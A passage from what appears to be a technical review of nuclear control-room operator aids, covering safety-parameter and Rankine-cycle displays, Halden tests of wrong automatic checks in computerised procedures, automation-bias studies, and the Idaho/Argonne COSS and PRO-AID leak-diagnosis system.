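Woods also found that crews usually detected the first failure without trouble, although the NRC had made help with detection the display's primary purpose. Their main difficulty came later, when they made a mistake or something else failed and they received poor feedback about the results of their actions. Without help from the Westinghouse display, they generally did not correct such errors before the test ended. When someone did correct one, it was usually the instructor, or the correction took up to eight minutes.

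In one test, an operator misread a gauge and reported that a damaged steam generator was empty, but a colleague saw on the safety display that it still contained water. In another, the pressurizer level was falling, so the crew closed a line that was draining water from the loop and then checked the display to confirm that the level had stopped falling. Helping crews follow the effects of their actions was among the most useful things the display did, though the NRC had treated this function as optional.

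These results do not show how much the displays improved crews' overall performance. The training schedule and differences between crews' strategies prevented a statistical comparison with crews who had no safety display. Woods also worked for the company that had designed the more successful prototype. Dick reports the NRC staff's preliminary view that the tests supported the design's basis but that the finished display might need more testing.

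Blackman and Gilmore did include a comparison without an extra display. They recruited 20 current or former operators of a test reactor in Idaho and assigned them at random to five groups. All controlled a simulated plant from a touch screen. Four groups also had a safety display, which was a star, bars, meters or a graph of pressure against temperature, while the fifth had only the touch screen. Each operator tried to control six faults, including a ruptured steam generator tube and a stuck-open pressurizer valve. The researchers measured how far key readings strayed, how long they stayed outside their limits and how well the operator's actions matched an ideal sequence.

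The operators did better without the extra display. Dividing their attention between two screens may have hurt them more than the second screen helped. The touch screen was already a kind of safety display, though, because it put the necessary readings and controls close together, while a real control room of that period spread them over long panels. The experiment also had only about four people in each group, too few to settle which format was best. Earlier, Petersen, Smith and colleagues (1982), in *An Empirical Examination of Evaluation Methods for Computer Generated Displays*, had tested the star, bars and meters by showing them to operators for a few thousandths of a second. Such tests can measure how easily people perceive an abnormal value, but not whether a display helps them control a plant.

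### The Rankine-cycle display

In a star display, designers choose which readings sit next to each other, so the shape has no physical meaning of its own. Leo Beltracchi of the NRC instead drew the plant's readings on a diagram that engineers use to describe steam power. *Encoding a Model-Based Display with Dynamic Data* explains that the software builds the picture from measured values and the known properties of water.

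The diagram plots temperature on the vertical axis and entropy, a quantity that increases as a substance absorbs heat, on the horizontal axis. A dome-shaped curve marks where water boils. Liquid water lies to the left of the dome, a mixture of water and steam inside it, and dry steam to the right. The water's path through the steam generators, turbine and condenser and back forms a closed loop on the diagram, called the Rankine cycle.

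Beltracchi's display adds the primary coolant as a small four-sided figure to the left of the dome. Its upper edge marks the temperature of the coolant leaving the reactor, and its lower edge marks the temperature of the coolant returning. The gap between them is proportional to the heat passing to the steam generators. The distance from each edge to the dome shows how far that coolant is below boiling. If the coolant approached boiling, the figure would move toward the dome, and an operator would see the margin shrink without calculating it. Small boxes show the water levels in the pressurizer, steam generators and condenser.

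*Evaluation of a Rankine-Cycle Display for Nuclear-Power-Plant Monitoring and Diagnosis* (Vicente, Moray and colleagues, 1996) reports the first formal test of the display. The test compared it with a screen of 35 separate meters and with the same meters plus a graph of pressure against temperature. Brookhaven describes three groups of 42 participants: undergraduate engineering students, graduate students and professional operators. Each person used one of the displays to watch nine events from a training simulator, each lasting two to four minutes. They then answered questions about what they had seen, judged whether anything was abnormal and, if so, tried to diagnose it.

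People who used the Rankine display detected and diagnosed faults more accurately than those who used either alternative. Operators did better than both groups of students. However, people with the meters recalled exact values better. The Rankine display therefore seems to have improved participants' understanding of the plant's condition but weakened their memory for exact values, which matters if an operator must later report a number or compare it with a limit.

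The operators disliked the Rankine display, partly because it was unfamiliar and partly because it lacked the alarms they normally used for diagnosis. Even they scored only 78% for detection and 45% for diagnosis. Brookhaven suggests that they might have done better with their usual equipment. It also considers the comparison biased, because few designers would offer 35 individual meters as a serious alternative. The Rankine display differed from the meters in both content and form, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of the content from that of the form.

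The display also did not cover everything the NRC required of a safety display. It gave no information about the nuclear reaction, radioactivity or the containment building. Its scale was too coarse to show small changes in pressure, subcooling margin or pressurizer level, and it apparently had no way to show trends. An operator might recognise the pattern of a leak but be unable to judge how fast the margin was shrinking. Brookhaven proposes a fairer test in which researchers would add the missing readings and compare the expanded display with an ordinary safety display.

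### When one sensor fails

A single faulty sensor can distort a combined display. Suppose coolant is at 325 °C and 15.5 MPa, with a subcooling margin of 20 °C, and the pressure sensor fails and reads 13.5 MPa. The software will calculate a boiling point of 334 °C instead of 345 °C and show a margin of only 9 °C, although nothing in the plant has changed. An operator with separate gauges could see one pressure reading disagree with the others, but on a combined display the bad reading may move several lines with no obvious sign of the source.

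Moray and colleagues found that the Rankine display became very difficult to interpret in one event when only one of its 35 measurements failed. They warned that such displays "can fail in catastrophic ways" and that their advantages in other events might not make up for this. They added that few designers had tested such displays thoroughly over a wide range of abnormal conditions.

Operators who have seen failed sensors distort the display may also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a real fault as another bad sensor, much as the Three Mile Island crew explained away the hot drain pipe. Signal validation can help by removing a bad reading before the software uses it, if the plant has other sensors or a model to check it against. Operators also need a way to see the original readings behind the shape, and practice in switching to them. According to an NRC report, the agency included guidance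 on failing digital instruments in the 2020 edition of its display guidelines.

### Ecological displays

The Rankine display is an example of ecological interface design, an approach that Kim Vicente and Jens Rasmussen developed. Designers first describe a plant at several levels, from its purpose, through physical principles such as the conservation of mass and energy, down to individual pumps and valves. They then try to show the relations between these levels. A fault breaks an expected relation, so operators may be able to see the fault even if nobody anticipated it.

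Much of the early evidence came from a small simulated process called DURESS, in which people control the temperature and level of two tanks. In the ecological version, a line joins the flow into each tank to the flow out of it, and the slope of the line shows whether the level should be rising or falling. Many students in the department store experiment failed to work out this relation from graphs of arrivals and departures. A later version added a second, dashed line based on a model of the tank. A gap between the two lines indicates a leak.

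Brookhaven reviews one experiment in which six students each controlled the process in 224 trials over six months. Those with the ecological display detected faults sooner, diagnosed them more accurately and corrected them faster. The others, who had only the state of the equipment and basic readings, sometimes recognised a fault only after their normal actions had failed, and then dealt with it by trial and error. In trials without faults, the two groups performed about equally well on average, but the ecological group was more consistent.

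Another experiment added graphs of recent flows and levels to both kinds of display. The graphs did not clearly improve how people managed faults, and sometimes made it worse. The dashed line from the model sped up detection, but only for leaks, the fault it was meant to reveal. This may be because a trend graph shows that a level is falling, whereas the model shows that it is falling more than the known flows can explain. The experiments did not test this explanation directly.

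Brookhaven has several reservations about this work. The ordinary display gave valve positions but no flow rates, which most real process displays would include, so some of the advantage could come from giving people information that the other group lacked. The participants were students, the groups were often tiny, and a complete process fitted on one screen. A nuclear plant needs many screens, and its operators have alarms, procedures and long training.

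### Tests with crews at Halden

Researchers addressed some of these doubts in the Halden project's simulator in Norway. Lau and Jamieson describe the simulator in *Ecological interface design for the condenser subsystems of a boiling water reactor* as a full-scale model of a 1,300-megawatt Swedish plant. They designed displays for its condenser, and Kwok (2007) studied displays for the turbine systems in *Ecological Interface Design for Turbine Secondary Systems in a Nuclear Power Plant*. The condenser and turbine systems are on the steam side of the plant, so the tests did not cover a complete control room built on ecological principles.

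Burns, Jamieson and colleagues compared licensed operators' situation awareness with ecological and traditional displays. The ecological displays had an advantage in scenarios beyond those the plant was designed for, where operators could not rely on procedures, but not in scenarios within the design, where procedures were available. In *Providing Operator Support During Monitoring for Unanticipated Events Through Ecological Interface Design*, Lau, Jamieson and colleagues also found a benefit limited to certain conditions. Their ecological displays helped operators monitor for unanticipated events better than displays based on diagrams of the equipment did, but made no difference to other types of task.

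The two papers share four authors and come from the same research programme, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent results would be. Their finding does fit the purpose of the displays. When a procedure tells operators which readings to check and how to respond, a picture of the underlying physics may add little. The Three Mile Island crew faced a combination of readings that no procedure covered, and the Halden displays helped in events of that kind. But operators spend far more time on events that procedures do cover, so a utility would have to decide whether a benefit in rare events justifies the training and redesign. Operators would also need enough routine practice with the display to understand it during a rare event.

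A new display also changes how a crew shares information. For Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Integrating Digital and Conventional Human-System Interfaces* (2002), Emilie Roth and John O'Hara observed crews from Beznau, a Swiss plant, training with graphic displays, a new alarm system and computerised procedures. With paper procedures, the shift supervisor had asked the other operators for readings. The computerised procedures supplied those readings directly, so the operators could monitor more of the plant themselves. Crews liked the systems and reported less work. The supervisor and the operators also had a better chance of catching each other's mistakes, because they now judged the plant from different sources. But the old exchange of readings had kept everyone informed, and without it crew members had to deliberately tell one another what they had seen.

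## The Halden tests of wrong automatic checks in computerised procedures

The computerised procedures at Beznau gave the shift supervisor readings that colleagues used to read out. Some newer systems also compare each reading with the condition in the procedure and show the result as a symbol, so a crew could work through many steps without looking at a gauge. Researchers at the Halden project tested what operators do when the symbol is wrong.

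### From readings to a tick or a cross

Most plants still use paper procedures. Fernandes, Bisio and Bye (2024), in *Adaptive Automation in Control Rooms*, describe how each operator works from a printed copy, writes notes and times on it, and reads steps aloud so that colleagues can follow. A typical step in an emergency procedure gives a condition, such as a pressure above a certain value, and the action to take if the plant does not meet it.

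An IEEE standard divides computerised procedures into three types. Type 1 systems display the procedure text on a screen. Type 2 systems also read live plant data and can check whether a condition is met, but cannot operate equipment. Type 3 systems can send commands to equipment and run whole sequences of steps.

The Halden researchers used a system modelled on that of the AP1000, a Westinghouse reactor with a digital control room. It puts a green tick beside a step if the plant meets the condition and a red cross if it does not. Bye (2020), in *Experiments performed in Halden simulators, the link between technology and crew roles*, defines the two ways in which the symbol can be wrong:

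| Symbol | Plant meets the condition | Plant does not meet the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Green tick | Correct | False positive: the crew may skip an action the plant needs |
| Red cross | False negative: the crew may take an action the plant does not need | Correct |

Even a correct tick, like the green light in the worked example of falling pressure and temperature, does not show how fast a margin is shrinking. It can also go out of date. Suppose a step requires a subcooling margin above 15 °C, and the system ticks it at minute 5 of the example. Two minutes later, the crew may have moved on, and the plant would no longer meet the condition. Type 2 systems can keep monitoring a condition after the crew has passed the step, but only where the procedure calls for it.

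A wrong tick can come from a single bad input. If the pressure signal in the same example froze at minute 5, the software would keep using a boiling point of 329 °C. At minute 10, with the coolant at 300 °C, it would calculate a margin of 29 °C and display a tick. The true margin would be 11 °C, and the coolant would be about five minutes from boiling. An operator who checked the tick against a graph of the calculated margin would see the margin growing. The operator would need a second pressure sensor to find the error.

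### What the pilot study found

Taylor, Hildebrandt and colleagues (2018), in *Operator Response to Failure of a Computerized Procedure System*, describe a pilot study they ran at a training simulator in 2016. Unlicensed operators faced three kinds of failure: the system evaluated a step wrongly, lost track of which step the crew had reached, or shut down completely and left them with paper procedures.

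According to Bye, the participants identified the false crosses but not the false ticks. Fernandes and colleagues, who include Bye, give a less clear-cut account of the same study. They write that participants always checked the steps for themselves, whatever the system displayed, but still sometimes missed a wrong symbol. Wrong symbols were especially hard to detect when they matched what the operator expected. The study shows that operators can miss a false tick, but neither account gives error rates, and Taylor and colleagues meant the pilot to identify topics for later research.

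The two accounts also suggest different remedies. If participants had trusted the ticks without checking, a rule telling them to check might be enough. If they checked and still missed the error, though, they may have looked at the right reading but seen the value they expected, and having the same person look again might not help.

People probably miss wrong ticks more often than wrong crosses. A red cross interrupts the work, and someone is likely to look at the reading and find the mistake before the crew takes the alternative action. With a green tick, the crew can carry on. Ticks are also nearly always right in a well-made system, so an operator who checks every one may confirm hundreds of correct ticks before finding an error.

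What operators expect could matter more than whether they see a tick or a cross, though. The indicator light at Three Mile Island worked much like a false tick. It went out when the crew expected the relief valve to close, and they accepted that the valve had closed. But a crew that believed a pipe had broken might accept a false cross that fitted this belief and question a correct tick. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to vary what operators expect as well as which symbol is wrong.

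In the other failures, the system lost track of the current step or shut down, and some participants struggled to remember where they were in the procedure. Fernandes and colleagues see this as a sign that operators can come to rely too heavily on features like step tracking. Someone working on paper can mark each finished step and use the marks to find their place again.

### The follow-up at a plant's simulator

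In a follow-up study at a nuclear plant's training simulator, the researchers did not see the problem with false ticks. Bye says "The crew checked everything" and attributes this to the plant's conduct of operations, the written rules for how a crew works. The rules required this way of working, and the crew had practised it.

The follow-up changed several things at once. The participants were a plant's own crew, presumably licensed, and they worked under rules that required them to check. Bye attributes the result more to the rules and training than to the licence. If that is right, a licensed crew at a plant with looser rules might miss the same wrong ticks that the pilot's participants missed. A few runs without an error also cannot rule out an occasional miss by the follow-up crew.

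Bye then asks, "What about workload?" Checking everything uses up much of the time that the automatic evaluation was meant to save. In a hypothetical procedure with 40 steps and three readings per step, a crew that spent ten seconds on each reading would need 20 minutes for the checks alone, while the coolant in the worked example boils after about 15 minutes. Bye also cites a 2014 study by Kim, Jung and Kim, which found that computerised procedures increased the shift supervisor's workload, mainly because the supervisor had to confirm so many steps.

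This kind of checking is harder in difficult events. In an earlier Halden study that Bye summarises, observers rated how well crews thought and consulted together, and the researchers compared the ratings with the time each crew took to diagnose an accident. The correlation was 0.01 in a textbook version of the accident and −0.60 in a complex version, where crews with higher ratings tended to reach the diagnosis sooner. A crew that checks every tick in a routine exercise may therefore do so less well when several things have failed and the procedure does not quite fit the situation.

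A second person can catch what the first one missed, but only if the two check independently. If two operators each missed one false tick in five, and their misses were unrelated, both would miss only one in 25. That advantage shrinks if the second operator expects the same answer or assumes that the first has already looked. The shift technical advisor is supposed to provide an independent view, but in a Halden study of Swedish operators the advisor did not improve crews' general performance. Bye suggests that advisors had become ordinary team members and took on tasks from the supervisor. The advisors seemed to have a better overview when they watched the crew by video from another room.

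Experience in working plants is less reassuring than the follow-up. Four French reactors of the N4 design, which started operating in the late 1990s, have a system that selects the emergency procedure from the state of the plant. Fernandes and colleagues cite a review from 2000, which reported that crews had trouble understanding the system's logic and seemed to accept its recommendations when in doubt. But during an incident at the Civaux 1 reactor in May 1998, operators decided to take actions that the procedure did not call for, and working outside the system slowed them down.

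Operators can also check less as they get used to a system. In another Halden study, operators supervised software that carried out most of a procedure automatically, with a paper copy beside them. Most of them checked the software against the paper at first, but stopped once it had performed as expected. In a later round, operators learned the system together before the test, and none of them used the paper. Fernandes and colleagues think that this group came to trust the software sooner. The software was working properly, so trusting it did no harm, but the operators were no longer making the comparison that would have revealed an error.

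### Does automation bias affect experts?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated output and neglect evidence that contradicts it. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, a review for nuclear safety assessors, separates errors of omission from errors of commission. People make an error of omission when they fail to act because the automation gave no warning, as when a crew overlooks a leak that the detection software missed. They make an error of commission when they follow a wrong output despite evidence against it. An operator who accepts a false tick makes an error of commission, even if the result is that nobody closes a valve.

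The pilot study only partly fits this definition, because its participants did look for contrary evidence. Research in other fields gives a better idea of how strong the bias is. Reviewers disagree about how far the bias applies to experts.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research by an international group of experts, treats automation bias as an established risk of using AI that varies with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result. It cites an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI system's suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong one when doing so took extra work. Operators who reject a tick from an automatic check also take on extra work, because they must find out what is wrong and decide how to proceed.

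Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, reviewed experiments with AI systems that explain their recommendations and found weaker support for automation bias among experts. Nine experiments found the bias and four did not. Five of the nine recruited people through Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks to judge matters in which they had no stake, such as whether a criminal would reoffend. Two gave experts tasks unlike their own work. Three gave experts realistic tasks and found much weaker evidence of the bias. All four experiments that found no bias also gave experts realistic tasks.

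These counts are not exact, since the breakdown of the nine studies adds up to ten. The experiments compared also differed in many other ways. Still, the comparison matches the difference between the two Halden studies. A plausible reason, given in the survey, is that people paid by the task have little incentive to examine a recommendation carefully.

Other evidence shows that wrong automated advice can still mislead experts. Stein reports that in controlled studies of medical decision support, clinicians changed a correct answer to a wrong one after consulting the system in 6% to 11% of cases. When researchers gave trainee doctors wrong computer readings of heart traces, their accuracy fell from 57% to 48%. In another experiment, accurate AI raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while biased AI lowered it by 11.3 points. Adding explanations to the biased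 AI barely helped, and accuracy was still 9.1 points below the baseline. In flight simulators, pilots shut down an engine in response to a false alert after saying they would not.

Experience does not always make people more sceptical either. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, certified airport screeners complied with a diagnostic aid more often than novices did. Compliance alone does not demonstrate a bias, since it could be sensible if the aid was usually right. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* offers a more direct comparison. In that experiment, dermatologists relied only very slightly less on wrong advice than on right advice.

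Experts can also trust advice too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, so the predictions did not improve their performance on average. An operator who discounts a correct warning may lose as much time as one who believes a wrong one. A test that presented only wrong advice would not detect this mistake, and the most distrustful crew would score best.

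*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2020) provides the strongest nuclear evidence against a general bias. It tested the lumberjack model, in which more automation helps people in routine work but leaves them worse off when it fails. Licensed crews carried out realistic procedures in a full-scope simulator with different degrees of automation. Contrary to the model, the crews' situation awareness rose with more automation, and the predicted harm did not appear when the automation failed. Jamieson and Skraaning warn against applying results from simple laboratory tasks to complex work. Their result is weaker evidence about bad advice, because automation that fails to do its job can be easier to notice than a believable wrong answer.

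The evidence suggests that trained crews with a duty to check will catch many errors that students or paid volunteers would miss. However, Stein notes that although experiments found fewer errors among people who felt personally accountable, following a procedure did not by itself give the same protection. Stein also notes that teams were no better than individuals at responding to problems the automation had failed to flag. A plant therefore cannot assume that a written rule or a second person in the room will be enough to catch errors.

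### Wrong advice about where things are heading

A tick is relatively easy to check because the answer is on a gauge, but a forecast is harder. If software estimates that a tank will reach its trip point in 20 minutes, no instrument displays the true figure, and the operator has to judge from the trend whether the estimate is reasonable. Ziadeh and Knoche note that most studies that found automation bias involved predictions, and that people also rely more on AI when they have more variables to consider or when the data conflict. All of these conditions are common when a plant is moving toward a limit. The follow-up study's good result with ticks may therefore not extend to forecasts.

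The closest experiment on this question comes from medicine. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) describes a study by Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods, the same Woods who tested the first safety displays for Westinghouse. In the study, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses remotely monitored simulated patients and judged whether each was heading for an emergency. Each participant reviewed ten cases and rated their concern from 0 to 10. They always had the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also had a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, notes that highlighted relevant data, both, or no AI help.

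Accurate predictions improved participants' performance by 50% to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100% on the researchers' measure, even when the notes beside it did not support the prediction. Rayo described the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar, as an "indicator that swept everything else away". The notes made little difference overall.

Nearly all the participants were students, but the task closely resembled work they were training to do, so the survey's argument about expertise may not explain the result. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, the researchers' own account in AI Frontiers, rejects lack of effort as the cause. The nurses did not reliably recognise when the AI was wrong. Reactor operators have more training and work in crews, but they would face much the same conflict if a confident forecast disagreed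 with a set of graphs.

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have given licensed or student reactor operators wrong advice from an AI aid. A 2025 student experiment in a similar setting, *Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant*, compared a procedure that acted only with the student's consent with one that ran by itself unless something unusual happened. Students rated time pressure higher with the more automatic version (28 on average, against 19), but their overall workload did not differ significantly. The experiment measured workload and trust, not whether students noticed wrong output. *Novices as models of expert operators*, which reports research sponsored by the NRC, supports using students in place of licensed operators to study workload. It does not show that they are good substitutes in studies of wrong advice, where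 spotting the error may depend on knowledge of the plant.

Researchers also do not appear to have tested whether an accurate summary makes operators worse at judging where the plant is heading. The Halden studies tested whether people notice a wrong symbol. A correct tick could still do harm if it led a crew to pay less attention to how fast the margin was shrinking. To measure this, researchers would have to ask operators about the trend as well as the procedure step.

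Halden has begun work on some of these gaps. *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) outlines experiments in which an operator works alone on a small-reactor simulator while the automation hides a fault or works against another automatic system. It also lists misleading operator support among the possible automation failures.

*AI and Operational Boundaries* describes what Bye calls a "wild idea" that a language model could give operators good and bad advice in random order, so that they have to stay alert. Deliberately wrong advice would create a new hazard in a working control room, but a training simulator could use it safely. Stein reports that, in aviation, training with deliberate automation failures reduces automation bias more than warnings do but does not eliminate the bias.

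## The Idaho and Argonne system that found a leak before the alarms

The Computerized Operator Support System (COSS) looks for faults before any alarm or procedure indicates them, whereas a tick in a computerised procedure concerns one condition that the procedure lists. Idaho National Laboratory designed the screens, and PRO-AID, a diagnostic program from Argonne National Laboratory in Illinois, finds the faults.

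COSS draws part of the plant as a piping diagram. When PRO-AID finds a fault, the screen outlines the suspect parts in yellow-green and shows a message describing the problem, along with a procedure for dealing with it. Ulrich and colleagues also describe a countdown that would show how long operators have before they must act. They do not report how accurate the countdown was or whether crews used it.

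The team first built COSS for the chemical and volume control system, which keeps the water in the pressurizer at the right level. The system's letdown line takes coolant out of the primary loop, then cools and filters it, and its charging line pumps the coolant back.

### From readings to faults

PRO-AID relies on the laws of conservation. In steady operation, the water entering a length of pipe must equal the water leaving it, and the pressure lost along the pipe depends on the flow. Nguyen, Ponciroli and colleagues, in *A Digital Twin Approach to System-Level Fault Detection and Diagnosis*, express these two relations as

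flow in − flow out = 0

pressure in − pressure out = *a* + *b* × flow + *c* × flow²

The program estimates *a*, *b* and *c* from data recorded while the equipment was working properly, then puts live readings into the equations. The difference between the two sides of an equation, called the residual, should stay near zero unless a part or a sensor fails.

Each residual depends on certain parts and sensors, so different faults disturb different sets of residuals. Suppose a pipe has a flow meter and a pressure sensor at each end. Software can then make three comparisons:

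| Fault | Inlet flow and outlet flow | Pressure drop and inlet flow | Pressure drop and outlet flow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak partway along | Mismatch | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Blockage | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Faulty pressure sensor | Match | Mismatch | Mismatch |
| Faulty inlet flow meter | Mismatch | Mismatch | Match |
| Faulty outlet flow meter | Mismatch | Match | Mismatch |

If all three comparisons show a mismatch, a leak is the only single fault in the table that fits. A blockage and a faulty pressure sensor produce the same pattern as each other, so the software would need another reading to tell them apart. Without the inlet flow meter, the software could make only the last comparison. It could then no longer tell a leak from a blockage, because both would make the pressure drop larger than the outlet flow could explain.

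PRO-AID can sometimes calculate a missing reading from other measurements. Nguyen and colleagues call the result a virtual sensor. The program must keep track of every part and instrument behind each virtual sensor, because a fault in any of them would make the calculated value wrong.

A simulated leak in the charging line shows how an indirect reading can help decide between two explanations of a fault. *Systematic Construction of Qualitative Physics-Based Rules for Process Diagnostics* (Reifman and Wei, 1995) used it to demonstrate PRODIAG, the forerunner of PRO-AID. PRODIAG considered only whether each reading was rising, falling or steady. Pressure fell and the flow before the leak rose, which could mean that water was escaping or that the line's resistance to flow had dropped. There was no flow meter beyond the leak to show which. A few seconds later, the water leaving a heat exchanger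 farther along became warmer, which implied that less water was passing through it. Since more water was going in and less was coming out, PRODIAG inferred that water was being lost in between. It then searched the piping diagram for parts that could cause such a loss and correctly identified a break.

In a blind test on 39 events from a training simulator, PRODIAG correctly identified 37 within 40 seconds. For some of these, it could only narrow the cause to two or more candidates.

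Residuals are never exactly zero because sensors are noisy, so PRO-AID uses a statistical test to identify those too large to be chance. It then works back from the pattern of mismatches to the faults that could have caused it. Argonne National Laboratory says the current version lists these faults from most to least probable.

The statistical test takes time to respond to a fault. *Integrating LLMs for Explainable Fault Diagnosis in Complex Systems* (Dave, Nguyen and Vilim, 2024) reports a trial in which staff at a liquid-sodium test loop added a false 10 °C to one temperature sensor. Five residuals responded about a minute later, and their pattern matched only a fault in that sensor.

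### Two small leaks in a simulator

Ulrich and colleagues ran two studies in a full-scale control room simulator at Idaho. Two crews took part in August 2016 and a third in August 2017. Each crew had three licensed operators, and all nine came from the same plant, which Menser (2024), in *Staying Ahead of the Curve*, identifies as Palo Verde in Arizona.

In the first study, a failed temperature control reduced the cooling of the letdown water, and valves closed automatically as the water warmed. Each crew handled this fault on a copy of the plant's existing boards, on a new digital display and on COSS. PRO-AID was not yet connected to this plant's simulator, so the researchers had run it on recorded data and built the results into the display.

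By the second study, PRO-AID was reading live data from the simulator. The simulated plant was at full power when a small leak started in the letdown line. PRO-AID detected a fault within 18 seconds, while the plant's readings took 26 minutes to reach the alarm setpoints. But the program could only narrow the fault's location to between an isolation valve and a set of filters. It also could not distinguish a break from a blockage, probably because, as in the pipe example, both reduce the flow and pressure farther along.

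COSS advised the crew to use the loss-of-letdown procedure, isolate the line and keep the plant running. Isolating the line would stop a leak anywhere in that stretch, so the crew could act without knowing its exact location. They would still need to know whether the pipe had broken, because a break would spill radioactive coolant outside the containment building.

In the other scenario, a seal on one of the reactor coolant pumps leaked too slowly to set off an alarm. PRO-AID traced the fault to the seal within a few seconds. After COSS alerted the operators, they examined the pump's pressures and diagnosed the leak within two minutes. They found the highlighted seal and the small trend graphs on the screen helpful.

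The diagnosis of the seal was probably better because the seal had better instruments. In separate simulations, Argonne National Laboratory found that PRO-AID could precisely identify a failed seal when it had the pressure across the seal and the temperatures on either side.

In the letdown scenario, PRO-AID found the leak almost 26 minutes before the alarms, but this does not show how much time it saved the crew. Operators watching the letdown flow might have noticed it falling well before an alarm. Ulrich and colleagues do not report how long a crew without COSS took to find the same leak.

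### What worried the operators

The operators valued the early warning, but they thought the highlighting could draw attention to the wrong information. In the letdown leak, they wanted COSS to direct them to the reduced flow, but it highlighted the parts that might have failed. Ulrich and colleagues agreed that the software would need to identify which readings matter most for each fault, but they had not yet determined how.

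Fewer sensors make the problem worse. Argonne tested PRO-AID on 20 simulated faults in the same type of system. When a flow control valve failed, the program identified only that valve. After the researchers removed a pressure sensor from the next component, PRO-AID highlighted a larger region. Argonne notes that such a broad diagnosis can be correct and still distract operators.

The operators also worried about cognitive tunnelling, which is fixing attention on a small part of the information and missing the rest. Unlike automation bias, it can happen even when the software is right. In the first study, operators seemed to respond faster when they had the computerised procedure at the control boards, but they said they tended to concentrate on it too much. One suggestion was for the supervisor to follow their progress from the desk while keeping an overview of the plant. The third crew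 pointed out that a wrong diagnosis could draw attention away from the real cause.

Operators strongly preferred trend graphs to text, because with a graph they didn't have to remember earlier values. But the first two crews warned that too many graphs could lead to "death by information". Some also wanted to set the axes themselves instead of letting the software rescale them, which can make a trivial drift fill the whole graph. The preference does not prove that graphs made the operators more accurate, since people in the epidemic experiments were more confident with graphs but forecast better from tables.

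Ulrich and colleagues respond to the concern about tunnelling with two main points. Operators can quickly dismiss a diagnosis they think is wrong, and COSS marks the suspect part on the overview display, where operators can compare it with the parts around it.

The option to dismiss a diagnosis helps only if operators doubt it, and a plausible error may give them little reason to. The overview is more useful, provided it shows the evidence against the diagnosis. If the software blamed a turbine valve for a problem in a steam generator, the turbine overview might not include the readings that would reveal the mistake.

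Operators can also check a diagnosis by assuming it is true and asking whether it would produce the symptoms they see. Dave and colleagues recommend making this check easy. Operators can use it to rule out a diagnosis that conflicts with the readings, but not to decide between two that fit. For example, a blocked letdown line would explain the reduced flow, but so would a leak.

Richard Vilim, who led Argonne's part of the project, describes PRO-AID in Menser's article as "an engine that reasons just like an operator would reason". This should make its diagnoses easier to follow, but an operator who applies the same logic to the same sensors may also repeat its mistakes.

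### When software replaces a reading

The third crew also tried a simpler version of COSS for the turbine controls, which did not use PRO-AID. Ulrich and colleagues proposed a detailed model of the turbine but did not build it for the study. They prepared four scenarios that simple comparisons could detect. For example, a valve's position might not match the steam flow, or one bearing might vibrate differently from its neighbours.

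The display showed the number of active faults, marked the affected part with a letter and described the problem. It gave no procedure and left the full diagnosis to the operators. But when it classified a reading as false, it could replace the value with an estimate and show a message about the change.

A good estimate saves operators from working with a number they know is wrong. But replacing a reading with an estimate can also remove the evidence that the software has misidentified the faulty sensor. Suppose a position sensor shows a valve 40% open, while the measured steam flow corresponds to 60%. If the software identifies the position sensor as faulty, it would display 60%. If the flow meter is the faulty instrument, the displayed position and flow are both wrong, yet they agree because both come from the flow meter. An operator who compared them would wrongly take the agreement as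 confirmation.

Replacing a reading can also hide a trend. Suppose three neighbouring bearings vibrate at 3, 9 and 3 millimetres a second, and software replaces the middle reading with the average of the other two. The display would show 3 for all of them. This would be sensible if the middle sensor had failed, but if the bearing itself was wearing out, its graph would stay flat while its vibration kept increasing.

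The message at least tells operators that a value is an estimate. The version they preferred also graphed the discrepancy behind the warning, which gave them some evidence to check. To judge the estimate independently, they would need to know which other readings it came from.

PRO-AID does something similar in its own calculations. According to Argonne, it automatically removes a sensor it judges to have failed and recalculates its virtual sensors, which prevents one bad instrument from corrupting later diagnoses. But removing a sensor also removes the comparisons that used it, so if the sensor was good, the program has fewer ways to detect the error. Ulrich and colleagues do not report testing whether a crew would notice that software had replaced a correct reading.

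### What nine operators can show

Many plants have fewer than 40 operators, so researchers can seldom recruit enough of them for a statistical comparison. Small studies can still reveal common problems. If a design flaw would trouble half of all crews, there is an 88% chance that it would trouble at least one crew in a study of three. For a flaw that would trouble one crew in ten, the chance is only 27%.

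A study of three crews cannot show that errors are rare. Even if all three handled a fault correctly, the true failure rate could be as high as 63% at 95% confidence. That calculation treats the crews as a random sample, although they all came from one plant. Only the third crew used COSS with PRO-AID running live.

The first study compared COSS with other displays, but each crew faced nearly the same fault three times and could have learned from the earlier attempts. The fault also developed slightly differently with COSS than with the existing boards. Ulrich and colleagues recognised that performance figures from so few people would have limited validity. They relied mainly on discussions after the scenarios in the first study and on operators thinking aloud in the second.

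*A Computerized Operator Support System Prototype* (Ulrich, Lew and colleagues, 2015) describes plans to evaluate the benefits with numbers as well as opinions, and discusses measures of trust, performance and situation awareness. Menser says that researchers collected simulator logs, eye-tracking data and questionnaires during the operator tests, but the 2017 report gives mostly comments and preferences. Its conclusion that the work "demonstrated the effectiveness" of such a system is too strong, because the studies showed only that PRO-AID could detect two simulated leaks early and that nine operators generally liked the idea.

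In a companion study in August 2017, Idaho National Laboratory timed a three-person crew, which started the turbine several minutes faster with digital controls. Starting a turbine is a different task from finding a hidden fault, so this result is weak evidence about COSS.

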